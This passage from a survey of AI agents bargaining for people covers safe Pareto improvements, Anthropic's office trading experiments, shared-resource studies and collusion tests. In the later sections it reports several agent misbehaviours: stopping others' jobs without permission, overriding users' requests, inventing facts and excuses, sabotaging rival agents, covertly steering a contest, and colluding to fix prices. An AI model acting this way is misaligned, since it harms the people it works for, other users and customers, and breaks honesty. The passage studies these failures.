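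Another approach leaves the disagreement unresolved but reduces the damage when talks fail. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, consider principals who let representatives bargain for them. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the representatives' instructions that leaves no principal worse off than under the original instructions, no matter how the bargaining would have gone.

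In their example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, want the same oil-rich desert. Each country's representative can demand it with an army or yield it while keeping an army for defence. If both demand it, they go to war. Under the new instructions, the representatives raise no armies but must treat a clash between two unarmed demands as if it were a war. The table gives Aliceland's payoff and then Bobbesia's:

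| Choices | Original payoffs | Payoffs the representatives act on under the new instructions | What the countries actually get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both yield | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives face the same incentives as before, so they should make the same choices. The only change is that a clash no longer leads to war. Neither country has to predict how often the representatives would clash or agree on who deserves the desert. Each country's instructions apply only if the other gives matching ones, because otherwise a country that raised an army against an unarmed rival would get 5 and the rival would get −5.

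An ordinary compromise is harder to agree on than a safe improvement, because a safe improvement benefits both sides whatever they expect, while the appeal of a compromise depends on their expectations. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, point out that if both drivers expect to win, neither will agree to let a coin toss decide the winner.

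*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) applies the idea to two AI assistants scheduling a meeting. The first time slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its own principal's favourite, there is no meeting. The assistants could safely improve on this by negotiating as before but taking the third slot if they fail to agree. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about what the principals believe, each principal does at least as well by using an agent willing to renegotiate in some such way.

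DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes a fallback that leaves neither side worse off than if it had given in to the other's demand. In the machine example, A's demand leaves B with a gain of 5, and B's demand leaves A with 6.67. A fallback that gave the firms exactly these gains would waste 3.33 hours, but both would do much better than with no deal.

### Would principals agree to a safe improvement?

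A fallback can encourage larger demands. With the one just described, A could raise its demand from 10 hours to 15 and still gain 6.67 if the talks failed, but B's gain would fall from 5 to 2.5. B would therefore want proof that A's agent is not bargaining harder because of the fallback. DiGiovanni calls one version of this condition participation independence, meaning that an agent makes the same demands whether or not the other side takes part in the safe improvement.

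Such proof is hard to provide. The assistants in the scheduling example can read each other's code, but a company is unlikely to show a rival its agent's model and instructions. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) instead studies safe improvements based on commitments that the other side can verify afterwards.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also assume two things about the representatives. The first is that the representatives never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, and that removing such options does not change how they play. The second is that they play two games the same way if the games have the same structure, even if the options have different names.

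The assumption that names don't affect how agents behave is doubtful for language models. Eom and Khandwekar found that haggling agents reached agreement far more often in Korean than in English, with the same goods and price targets. Similarly, a model told to treat a harmless clash as a war might take more risks than it would in a real war. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that labels and context can affect how people coordinate, but leave such effects out of their model.

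Principals may also disagree about which safe improvement to use. In an extended version of the desert example, another safe improvement would let Aliceland annex the desert peacefully after a clash. Aliceland would prefer this one, while Bobbesia would prefer the original. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that either country would still benefit from accepting the other's proposal. That is true, but it brings back the problem of flexible agents and stubborn partners. Less is at stake this time because the worst outcome is no longer war.

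Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several kinds of safe improvement on random two-player games with three to nine options per player, using 50,000 games of each size. Letting the players pay each other made safe improvements considerably more common and more valuable. It also tended to make choosing among them harder, since the players could divide the added gains in more ways.

They also show how players could sell the risk of a clash to an outsider. In one version of Chicken, each player loses 9 in a crash, and every other outcome gives the two a combined 6. The players agree that if their choices would have led to a crash, they will take a safe outcome instead and pay the outsider 24. This leaves them as badly off as a crash would have (6 − 24 = −18), so they have no reason to become more reckless. An outsider who expects each player to refuse to swerve one time in six would pay up to 24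 × 1/36 = 0.67 in advance, and the players would keep that money whatever happened.

Agents could also commit too early. DiGiovanni gives the example of two AI systems that each lock in a demand for 60% of a resource before seeing that the other has done the same. According to the agenda, current models reason poorly about safe improvements, so principals cannot count on their agents to suggest one.

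### Do today's language models fail this way?

A direct test would pair two models that each reach agreement with their own copies but divide the gains by different rules. The researchers would tell both models all the payoffs, so that secret limits could not explain a failure to agree. Recent studies have tested parts of this design, but none combines them all.

*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in 1,535 high-stakes scenarios. In 141 of these, the two sides had to choose the same option but preferred different ones, as in the concert game. The models achieved the best total payoff only 47% of the time on average, about as often as two players choosing at random would. When both sides also preferred the same option, the average was 80%. Claude Opus 4.5 did best in the concert-like scenarios, at 68%, and GPT-5 Nano did worst, at 23%. Across the benchmark,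 pairs of different models did about 6 percentage points worse than pairs of copies of the same model.

These failures are not evidence that the models disagree about what is fair, because the benchmark uses only symmetric games. In the concert-like scenarios, the same outcomes are best under the utilitarian, Nash and worst-off-first rules. The models had trouble choosing between two equally good outcomes without talking to each other. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found a similar weakness in copies of the same model. The copies coordinated well without communicating in most two-player games, but open-weight models did worse than the game-theoretic baseline when the two players preferred different outcomes.

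Different models can also coordinate easily in such games. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), eleven of twelve pairings settled mostly or entirely on the outcome that favoured the player in the first seat. That outcome was also listed first, so the models may have just followed the order of the options. Such an arbitrary convention prevents deadlock, but it always favours the same side.

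Language models sometimes reject a deal as unfair. In *Interactional Fairness in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), agents in a collaborative setting mostly accepted equal splits but almost always rejected splits of 7 to 3. They accepted 6 to 4 mainly when the proposer was respectful and explained the offer well. Two models with different thresholds for an acceptable split could therefore clash, but the study did not test this.

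*Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) comes closer to testing disagreement about fairness because it assigns attitudes to the agents. The researchers prompted six models to be greedy, fair or selfless in 2,700 ultimatum games, in which one player proposes a split and the other accepts or rejects it. They expected a greedy proposer to ask for at least 70% and a greedy responder to accept no less than 60%, demands that cannot both be met. However, a clash between two greedy agents is a conflict of interests rather than a disagreement about what is fair.

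Other results suggest that agents rarely deadlock over fairness. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, language models accepted most offers, while trading programs designed to maximise their gains often refused. *From Chats to Markets* reports that agents agreed easily but often missed terms that would have produced a larger or more evenly shared gain.

When talks fail, the cause may be a poor proposal. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had one model, Qwen3-Next-80B, play three representatives who each had a veto. The representative who chose which plan to put to a vote chose one that benefited all three groups in only 6 of 60 games. This rose to 31 of 60 when the prompt also stated how many groups each plan would benefit. The representatives approved every plan that helped all three groups, and each vetoed every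 plan that would have cost its own group points, so the deals failed because of the choice of plan.

Deadlock over fairness may become more common as developers train agents to bargain harder. An agent that accepts most offers rarely disputes what is fair, but one that holds out for what it considers a fair share could. Principals may want such agents, since people seem to judge offers from AI much as they judge offers from people. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) reports two experiments, with 2,658 participants in total, in which people considered it no more appropriate to reject a low offer from a language model than the same offer from a person.

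## What happened when agents traded real goods for real people?

In two experiments at Anthropic's offices, AI agents traded employees' belongings without supervision. People with a stronger model got better prices, but those with a weaker one gave their deals almost the same ratings. All the agents ran on Claude, Anthropic's family of models, so the experiments did not test how agents from different developers would fare against each other.

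### An office market run by agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in December 2025 when 69 employees in San Francisco let Claude agents buy and sell for them. Each employee had a budget of $100. Afterwards, Anthropic paid each of them that amount as a gift card, plus what they had earned from sales and minus what they had spent.

Claude first interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for that person's agent. The agents then traded on Anthropic's Slack. A program gave them turns in random order to list an item, make an offer or close a deal. Offers had no set format, and the agents never checked with the people they represented.

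Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only the deals from one of the all-Opus markets led to real exchanges, and participants did not learn which market it was until they had completed a survey. The evidence about Haiku therefore comes from simulated sales of real belongings, at prices their owners had said they wanted.

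In the market with real trades, the agents made 186 deals from more than 500 listings, worth just over $4,000 in total. The average participant took part in 5.4 deals, as buyer or seller. The goods included a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls, which one agent bought because the person it represented had told it to choose a gift for itself.

### What the stronger model was worth

In a market where every agent was Opus, one participant's agent asked for about $75 for a broken folding bicycle. The buyer's agent pointed to the tyres and a faulty latch and offered $55, and they settled on $65. When a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer, it got $38. A lab-grown ruby sold for $65 through Opus and $35 through Haiku. Opus asked for $60 and several interested buyers bid the price up, while Haiku asked for $40 and then came down. As in the Yale tournament, part of Opus's advantage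 came from a higher opening price.

These gaps of about $30 are roughly ten times the average. Anthropic estimated the average effect on prices by comparing sales of the same item in different markets, using the 161 items that sold at least twice. For the number of deals, it compared each person's results with one model to the same person's results with the other, which removes differences in what people owned and wanted. The table shows the main estimates. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large if there were no real effect. The last column shows the approximate range of true effects that would fit the data, calculated from the p-values.

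| Comparison | Estimated difference | p-value | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals completed, Opus user | +2.07 | 0.001 | +0.8 to +3.3 |
| Price received, Opus seller | +$2.68 | 0.030 | +$0.30 to +$5.10 |
| Price paid, Opus buyer | −$2.45 | 0.015 | −$4.40 to −$0.50 |
| Chance that an item sells, Opus seller | +6.6 points | 0.057 | −0.2 to +13.5 points |
| Satisfaction with a deal (1 to 7), Opus user | +0.22 | 0.378 | −0.3 to +0.7 |
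| Chance that an item sells, aggressive instructions | +5.2 points | 0.43 | −8 to +18 points |
| Price paid, buyer with aggressive instructions | +$0.56 | 0.778 | −$3.30 to +$4.50 |

Anthropic compares the price differences with the median price of $12, which makes each look like a fifth or more of the price. The mean price of $20.05 is a better comparison, because a few expensive goods raise both the mean price and the average difference. A better agent gained a seller about 13% of the mean price and saved a buyer about 12%. If the two effects add up, an item that an Opus agent sells to a Haiku agent costs $5.13 more than the same item sold by Haiku to Opus, a difference of about a quarter of the mean price.

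Opus sellers got $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. These averages are easy to misread because they don't compare the same goods. The $5.55 gap is more than twice the extra amount that buyers with a weaker agent paid for the same item, so much of it may reflect differences in the goods sold.

Prices alone do not show how the agents divided the surplus, which is the gap between the least the seller would accept and the most the buyer would pay. Suppose an item sells for about $20. If the seller would have accepted $10 and the buyer would have paid $30, a price increase of $2.68 moves 13% of the surplus to the seller. If their limits were $16 and $24, the same increase moves a third.

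The two extra deals may have been worth more to participants than the better prices, since the average person made only five or six deals. But Opus users probably made some of those extra deals in place of Haiku users, because once an Opus agent buys a lamp, no Haiku agent can buy it. The difference therefore doesn't show that everyone would have made two more deals if no one had used Haiku.

### How much can 69 people show?

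A sample of this size can reveal a fairly large effect if the comparison is precise enough. The estimate of two extra deals is the most reliable result because Anthropic assigned the models at random and compared the same person's results with each model. Only participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other count toward this comparison. They make up about half of the group, since each participant had an even chance of getting either model in each market. Even so, zero is well outside the estimate's range.

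The price advantages are less certain. Both ranges exclude zero, but they run from a few tens of cents to about $5. A separate test on 44 items, each sold by Opus in one mixed market and by Haiku in the other, estimated Opus's advantage as a seller at $3.64. Anthropic also warns that the agents chose which deals to make, so the estimates may be too high if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities.

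All the participants were volunteers from one office, trading with colleagues. One asked for an agent that would come across as nice and not as a haggler. Anthropic says it did not make the market especially competitive, and companies that profit from every extra dollar would give their agents different goals. Weaker agents also lost money in simulated retail sales and supply contracts, so the direction of the effect is more credible than it would be from 69 people alone, but its size could be very different elsewhere.

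### Did people notice a weaker agent?

After the trading, participants saw what their agents had bought and sold in all four markets and rated each deal's fairness from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Opus users were slightly more satisfied with their deals, but the difference was not statistically significant.

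The fairness ratings may hide some dissatisfaction. If one end of the scale meant unfair to the buyer and the other unfair to the seller, and a Haiku agent paid too much for a lamp and sold a bicycle for too little, the ratings for the two deals would fall on opposite sides of 4 and their average would still be close to 4. A better test would measure how far each rating fell from 4 in the direction of the person's own loss.

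Participants also ranked their four bundles of purchases and sales from best to worst. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus bundle higher and 11 the Haiku bundle. If each person had chosen by coin toss, the chance of a split at least this uneven would be about 35%. At least 20 of the 28 would have had to favor the same model for the difference to reach the usual threshold for significance.

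This result is equally consistent with people noticing a little and with people noticing nothing. If 61% of all users preferred the stronger agent's results, as in the sample, a survey of 28 people would detect that preference only about one time in six. A reliable test would need about 170 people. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* claimed in its headline that the losers "don't even notice", which these numbers can't establish. Anthropic concluded only that people on the losing side might not realise it.

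There are good reasons to expect that, whatever the survey's limits. The owner who gets $38 for a broken bicycle sees a completed sale at a plausible price. To learn that another agent would have got $65, the owner would need a second sale of the same bicycle, which Anthropic could simulate but an ordinary customer can't. Unlike a customer, the participants could compare four outcomes side by side, and many still preferred the Haiku one.

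They may also have cared more about which goods they got than about a few dollars. Someone who wanted a bicycle could reasonably prefer the Haiku result if their agent found one in that market, even at a poor price.

If users can't detect a poor bargainer, they have little reason to switch to a better one, so companies face little of the usual pressure to improve their product. In the survey, 46% of participants said they would pay for an agent like this. The service had worked, but their satisfaction with it is weak evidence of how well it had bargained. Dissatisfied customers are also hard to count, because 17 of the 69 participants did not finish the survey.

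### Project Swap and the missing information

In September 2026, Anthropic published Project Swap, a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched, haggled and made deals on an open trading floor. The aim was for everyone to take home a book they would enjoy.

Each participant also ranked ten books, which gave Anthropic a record of what people wanted that did not depend on what their agents had done. Project Deal had no such record. The agent's own ranking agreed with the person's on 61% of the 45 pairs of books, while guessing would match about half. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, though the agent still put nearly four in ten pairs in the wrong order.

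Such mistakes can cost more than weak bargaining. Suppose a reader values one book at $12 and another at $6. An agent that can get either for the same price but picks the $6 book costs its principal $6, more than twice the average advantage of an Opus buyer in Project Deal. Anthropic found that the book market fell short mainly because agents lacked information about their participants, and less because of how they traded. In an extreme case from Project Deal, an agent bought its principal the same model of snowboard he already owned.

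An agent with longer instructions, or one that could ask a question before closing a deal, would avoid some of these errors. In Project Deal, the agents could not receive more instructions or ask questions once trading began, and Anthropic says it does not recommend deploying agents that way. The agents also made up details to fill gaps. While arranging for one employee to spend a day with another's dog, an agent excused a delay by saying it had been busy moving into a new home.

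Anthropic then re-ran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model affected the results more than the instructions did. According to 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report, agents told to be tough and merciless had a slight advantage. Some of the more cooperative agents deliberately made concessions, including accepting books lower on their person's list, so that every agent could bring a book home.

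Suppose an agent could get either its principal's second choice or the fifth, but taking the second would leave another participant with nothing. A cooperative agent might take the fifth. This resembles the egalitarian bargaining rule, and it suited an event where everyone was supposed to get a book. In a sale between strangers, an agent that did the same would be spending its principal's money on someone the principal had never agreed to help.

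It is unclear how much of the tough agents' slight advantage would remain if everyone used a tough agent. Part of it may have come from cooperative agents that conceded, and there would be none of those in such a market. The advantage is therefore weak evidence that users as a group would gain from harsher instructions.

### Why did instructions matter so little?

The MIT competition seems to contradict this, since the wording of the prompts separated winners from losers. Part of the explanation is that all its agents ran on the same model, while Anthropic also varied the model, and the difference between Opus and Haiku is large. Instructions could have the same dollar effect in both settings and still look decisive in MIT's and minor in Anthropic's.

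The prompts also differed in content. The MIT entrants wrote theirs to win, and the best entry gave its agent a routine for preparing each negotiation. Participants in Project Deal mostly described a bargaining style, such as being friendly or making low opening offers. One wanted his agent to talk like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it did so throughout, so the agents could follow instructions. But unlike a description of style, a preparation routine can tell an agent how to calculate what a deal is worth. Such a routine may help a small model more than one that already plans well on its own.

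Tough bargaining also helps less in an open market than in a negotiation between two parties. If several agents want the ruby, they will bid up its price whether or not the seller's agent is aggressive. A buyer's agent that makes insultingly low offers may lose the item to another buyer.

Project Deal was a weak test of how instructions affect bargaining, because the instructions were not randomly assigned. Claude read the interviews and judged which participants had asked for aggressive bargaining, and those people differed from the rest in other ways. Their goods sold for about $6 more, but they had also asked for about $26 more in their interviews. After adjusting for the higher asking prices, Anthropic estimated the difference at about $1, which was not statistically significant.

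For buyers, the estimate is so imprecise that aggressive instructions could have saved them up to $3.30 per item or cost them up to $4.50 more. The possible saving is larger than the $2.45 that Opus saved its users, so although Project Deal did not detect an effect of aggressive instructions, it could not rule out a useful one. Anthropic notes that its result is in some tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that people's prompting strategies affect how their agents perform.

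The re-runs in Project Swap were better suited to this question because Anthropic could repeat the market many times, changing the instructions while keeping the people and the books the same. Tough agents did slightly better in these re-runs. Together, the experiments suggest that telling a capable agent to be tough helps a little, while a detailed strategy may help more. Giving Opus and Haiku agents the winning MIT prompt in the same market would show whether a good strategy can make up for a weaker model.

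### All the agents were Claude

Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 come from the same company and generation, so they differ mostly in capability, although training may also have given the smaller model different habits.

Agents from one family may understand each other unusually well. They write in similar ways and may share ideas about what counts as a reasonable compromise, such as meeting halfway on the price of a bicycle. Stastny and colleagues showed with much simpler agents that cooperation can break down when agents meet others that learned different norms, a problem that an all-Claude market can't reveal.

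Models from the same family may also treat each other more kindly. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested whether five models from different developers behave as if they care about other models' welfare. Across seven settings, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more regard for models of their own family than for others. Opus 4.8 was also more considerate when it had to give up little to help and when the other model expressed more distress.

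If this carries over to bargaining, a Claude agent might concede less to a Gemini agent than to another Claude, and either might give a better price to an agent that pleads hardship. The cowboy's agent pleaded hardship, describing the bicycle as its last hope, but got only a halfway compromise on price. One sale is too little evidence to show whether pleading helps. Cassel and colleagues measured consideration and help, which a model could offer to a subagent and still refuse to a rival in a sale.

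So neither experiment can show whether a principal would do better with one developer's agent than with another's. The Yale tournament and *PieArena* did mix agents from different developers, but the principals were invented and nothing was at stake. It would be straightforward to combine the two designs by running a market like Project Deal in which each participant's agent uses a model from a randomly chosen developer.

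### Agents in commercial use

Agents that already trade for money could provide such evidence, but in some of the best-known cases the agent traded with people. In an earlier experiment, Project Vend, Anthropic had Claude run a small shop in its office. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online. Claude did not take up the offer and gave up as much as $85 in profit, though no one had bargained against it.

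Customers pushed much harder at another shop run by an AI agent, in the newsroom of The Wall Street Journal. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that journalists talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock. An automatic price check would have stopped these giveaways, but not the Irn-Bru mistake, where the agent failed to recognise a good offer.

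Neither shop shows what would happen if the customer were another developer's agent. An agent would not think of every argument a person might, but it could try thousands at almost no cost. In the Yale tournament, o3 pushed some sellers below their minimum price through ordinary haggling, so an opponent does not need to be as inventive as a journalist to find this weakness.

Car buyers can already use an agent to negotiate with a professional seller. *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot* (Kern, 2026) describes CarEdge, a company whose tools compare dealers' offers and negotiate automatically for the buyer. The article centers on an interview with the company's chief executive, so it is evidence that the service exists but not an independent measure of what customers save.

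Kern also points out that a dealership controls which prices it discloses, which channels it uses and what conditions it attaches to an offer. If it refuses to deal with shopping agents, a buyer gains nothing from having an excellent model. The office markets avoided this problem by design. Everyone in Project Deal had agreed in advance to trade through agents, so the experiment measured what an agent can achieve when the other side is willing to deal with it.

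Commercial procurement is probably the most promising place to look for bargaining between agents from different developers. A supplier that starts using its own agent to deal with Walmart's may well choose another developer's model. But an average saving across supply contracts would not show which model bargained better, because even a mediocre agent could save money on the many small contracts that nobody previously had time to negotiate. To separate the model's effect from the benefit of negotiating at all, a company would have to randomly assign different models to similar contracts and record what each supplier used to negotiate.

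## How do agents fare over shared resources, contracts and disputes?

Agents that easily agree on a price often do badly when several of them share a resource or when a contract takes weeks to carry out. A failed sale leaves both sides where they started, but agents that can't agree on how to use a shared budget may spend it on work that nobody finishes. An agent that negotiates good contract terms also gains little from them if the other side breaks the contract.

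### One agent for everyone, or one each?

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) measured how much a group loses when each person has their own agent instead of sharing one. It simulated users in 77 scenarios across four settings. Researchers shared an overnight budget of tokens (the units of text by which AI companies measure usage), programmers shared the machines that test code before a release, patients needed urgent appointments at a full clinic, and groups ordered a meal or booked a trip together. Not everyone could have what they wanted, but useful compromises were possible.

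The table shows the results for two Anthropic models. The scores for the token budget and the code release are percentages of the best possible result, and those for the clinic and the group orders are success rates. The separate agents could send each other messages.

| Setting | Opus 5, one shared agent | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one shared agent | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
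| Token budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |
| Group meals and trips | 88% | 44% | 75% | 37% |

The study also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-terra and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-max, though not in every setting. All the agents in a team ran on the same model, so differences between developers' models didn't cause these losses. We don't know whether a mixed team would do even worse.

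Dividing a budget is harder than dividing the surplus from a sale because an even split can destroy most of the value. Suppose four researchers share 100 million tokens and each has a job that needs 50 million. No job finishes if each gets 25 million, but two finish if two of the researchers get all they need. The agents have to agree on whose work to drop, and they have no money to compensate the losers. In one of the actual scenarios, four users wanted 288 million tokens from a budget of 100 million. Larger teams scored lower, and the lower scores coincided with spending on unfinished work.

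Larger teams also had more agents that did nothing. With Sonnet 5, 66% of the agents in teams of four did anything, compared with only 10% in teams of sixteen. With GPT-5.6-sol, the share dropped from 82% to 25%. The thesis behind *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* found a similar weakness in its budgeting games, where poor coordination did more damage than exploitation.

In the clinic, the success of separate agents depended heavily on who held the information. When each patient explained everything in one call, separate GPT-5.6-sol agents succeeded 92.8% of the time, compared with 96.8% for a single agent. When the facts arrived over several calls, the rates were 56.9% for separate agents and 92.6% for a single agent. Messages between agents did not always help. Opus 5 teams that could only read the shared calendar and patient notes succeeded 81.0% of the time, compared with 69.5%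 for teams that could also write to each other.

### Takeovers, overrides and invented facts

Some agents took more of the token budget by stopping or shrinking another user's jobs without permission. Opus 5 agents never did this, Sonnet 5 teams did it 0.59 times per run, and the OpenAI and Alibaba teams did it 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether the other agent had consented, and Paliskara and colleagues did not check its verdicts against human judgments. This is a weakness because the comparison favours Claude.

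Runs with takeovers usually produced more value for the group than runs of the same scenario without them. An aggressive agent may stop a job that was never going to finish, which frees its tokens for one that will. But the person who owned the job loses it to someone else's agent without any negotiation.

Claude was less restrained with meals and trips, where agents often changed an order against another user's explicit request, for example by removing a dish that the user had asked for. This happened in 72% of runs with Opus 5, 74% with Sonnet 5, 65% with GPT-5.6-sol and 77% with GPT-5.6-terra. Agents also made claims about people that their information did not support, in 58% of Opus 5 runs and 53% of Sonnet 5 runs. The researchers did not check the OpenAI models for this.

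The agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the special request, but in a third to a half of cases it checked out before the message arrived. This caused many of the failed orders. Part of the loss therefore comes from the harness, which delivered messages only between an agent's turns.

### Which fixes worked?

No single fix worked in all four settings. For the token budget, the best fix was a team lead, an extra agent that directed the others and had no jobs of its own. Leads told to rank jobs by value did better than a single shared agent in groups of four and eight, but not in groups of sixteen. For the code release, it was enough to tell the agents which changes mattered most and to drop the last one. When the team also had a lead, these instructions raised the result to 97% for both Claude models.

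In the clinic, three instructions raised success to 95% for Opus 5 and 92% for Sonnet 5. The instructions were to give urgent patients a same-day visit instead of an alternative, act on information from other callers, and book before ending a call. These teams beat the single agent, but the single agent had not received the same instructions, so the comparison is biased toward the teams.

For meals and trips, a lead made no difference. Of the failed Opus 5 runs, 73% succeeded with a software check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, compared with 46% when the researchers simply ran them again. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 62% and 30%. Written rules against early checkout and unapproved changes helped less, because agents often broke them.

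A check on unread messages would work as well between rivals. A team lead is harder to use there, because it needs authority over everyone's agents and an honest account of what each job is worth. The simulated users had no reason to exaggerate that worth, but real principals competing for a budget would, for the same reason that sellers overstate their reservation prices.

### From sabotage to a contest

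Agents can also damage each other's work when their instructions are incompatible. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which three copies of one Claude model each had to convert the same program to a different programming language. At first, none knew about the others, but they soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled rival accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly killed rival processes, and disguised harmful code as another agent's work.

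Anthropic ran this test 120 times with each model. With Mythos 5, one of its most capable models, 98% of runs ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled. Capability alone does not explain the difference, because the Mythos models often locked the other agents out before agreeing to a truce.

A truce can still be a bad deal for some of the principals. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to adopt whichever language performed best in a contest. In one, the agent working in Rust reasoned privately that Rust would probably win, and looked for measures the others would see as neutral. The other two agents accepted the contest, lost, and abandoned their users' instructions. The agents were bargaining over the choice of test rather than a price. An agent that accepts a neutral-sounding test without checking whom it favours can lose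 everything its principal asked for.

Agents can also overload a shared system without trying to harm each other. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with automatic requests, up to 30 per second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

### When a good bargain harms outsiders

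Cooperation between agents is not always desirable. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, which summarizes a study of multi-agent risks, distinguishes three problems. In miscoordination, agents fail to cooperate despite shared goals. In conflict, they fail to cooperate because their goals differ. Collusion is undesirable cooperation, such as price fixing by competing sellers.

Anthropic tested for collusion with a Bertrand game, in which several sellers offer the same product and each names a price. Customers buy from the cheapest, so sellers have a reason to undercut each other until the price is close to cost. Three to eight Claude agents played, each with the same wholesale price and the goal of maximising its own profit. With a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. One agent argued in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the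 third round the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Without direct communication, they matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board.

Suppose four AI agents sell a product that they buy at $10, and 100 customers will each pay up to $20. Competition would push the price down to about $10 and leave the sellers with almost no profit. If they all charge $18 instead, each sells 25 units and earns $200 per round, while the customers together pay $800 more. All four agents would count as good bargainers if they were judged only by what they earned for their principals.

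Each seller is still tempted to cheat. By charging $17.99, one of them could sell to all 100 customers and earn $799 in a single round. If the others then drop to $10 for good, the cheat gives up $200 in every later round. With n sellers who value a dollar next round at d dollars now, keeping to the agreement pays if

d ≥ 1 − 1/n

For four sellers, d must be at least 0.75, and for eight it must be at least 0.875. Collusion should therefore be harder to sustain in a larger group. A public price list makes collusion easier to sustain because everyone sees a price cut immediately.

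The explicit agreements are clear evidence that these agents will collude. The price matching is weaker evidence, because sellers with equal costs also end up with equal prices when they compete. How far the price is above cost would distinguish collusion from competition, but Anthropic did not publish the prices or the number of runs.

The agents were also all Claude, and copies of one model tend to make the same choices. In an early version of a programming experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branch of the code the same name. Agents from different developers may find it harder to settle on a common price without talking, but they could agree on one through a private channel.

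### Three traders and no single price

A third party changes a negotiation even if everyone stays honest. The desk's owner will accept no less than $60, and its buyer will pay up to $100. If a second buyer will pay up to $90 and both bid, the price should end up between $90 and $100. The seller then gets at least 75% of the surplus without any skill at haggling. That is close to the 77% that o3, the toughest seller in the Yale tournament, averaged against single buyers.

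*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* tested trading among three players, with no single price to negotiate. Each player started with ten chips of every colour. Green chips were worth $0.50 to everyone, while each player had a private value between $0.10 and $1.00 for every other colour. The players took turns, nine in total, to offer chips of one colour for chips of another. Either of the other two could accept, and if both did, the trade went to one of them at random.

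Suppose Ann values red chips at $0.20 each, Ben values them at $0.90, and both value green chips at $0.50. If Ann gives Ben ten red chips for ten green ones, she gains $3 and he gains $4. If she accepts five green chips instead, she gains $0.50 and he gains $6.50. The total is $7 either way, but she may later need the other five green chips for a better trade. Players in the experiment sometimes accepted an early offer and then had too few chips left for a more profitable one.

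In the study, 216 people played 144 games, which were then repeated with the same chips and values for groups of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Bayesian agents. A Bayesian agent is a program that lists the values the other players might have, removes those their decisions rule out, and then makes the offer with the highest expected gain. The Bayesian agents created the most surplus, reaching 74% of the maximum in the simplest version of the game. GPT-4o did about as well as people, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse.

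Similar totals came from different ways of trading. People tended to offer one chip for one chip, which looks fair but ignores what the chips are worth. The language models sometimes offered up to five chips for each one they asked for, while the Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they gave.

Every group contained only one kind of player, so the results do not show how much a generous model would lose to a Bayesian agent or a person. Both models date from 2024 and the game allowed no conversation, so the Bayesian agents' lead and the models' generosity may not carry over to current models that can talk during the game.

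### Contracts that take weeks to carry out

In 2024, *Adversarial Negotiation Dynamics in Generative Language Models* set open-source models against each other in simulated contract negotiations. This small study was mainly a safety test of whether a rival could provoke a model into writing biased, harmful or legally problematic text. More recent studies also examine whether the contract is good and whether the agents keep to it.

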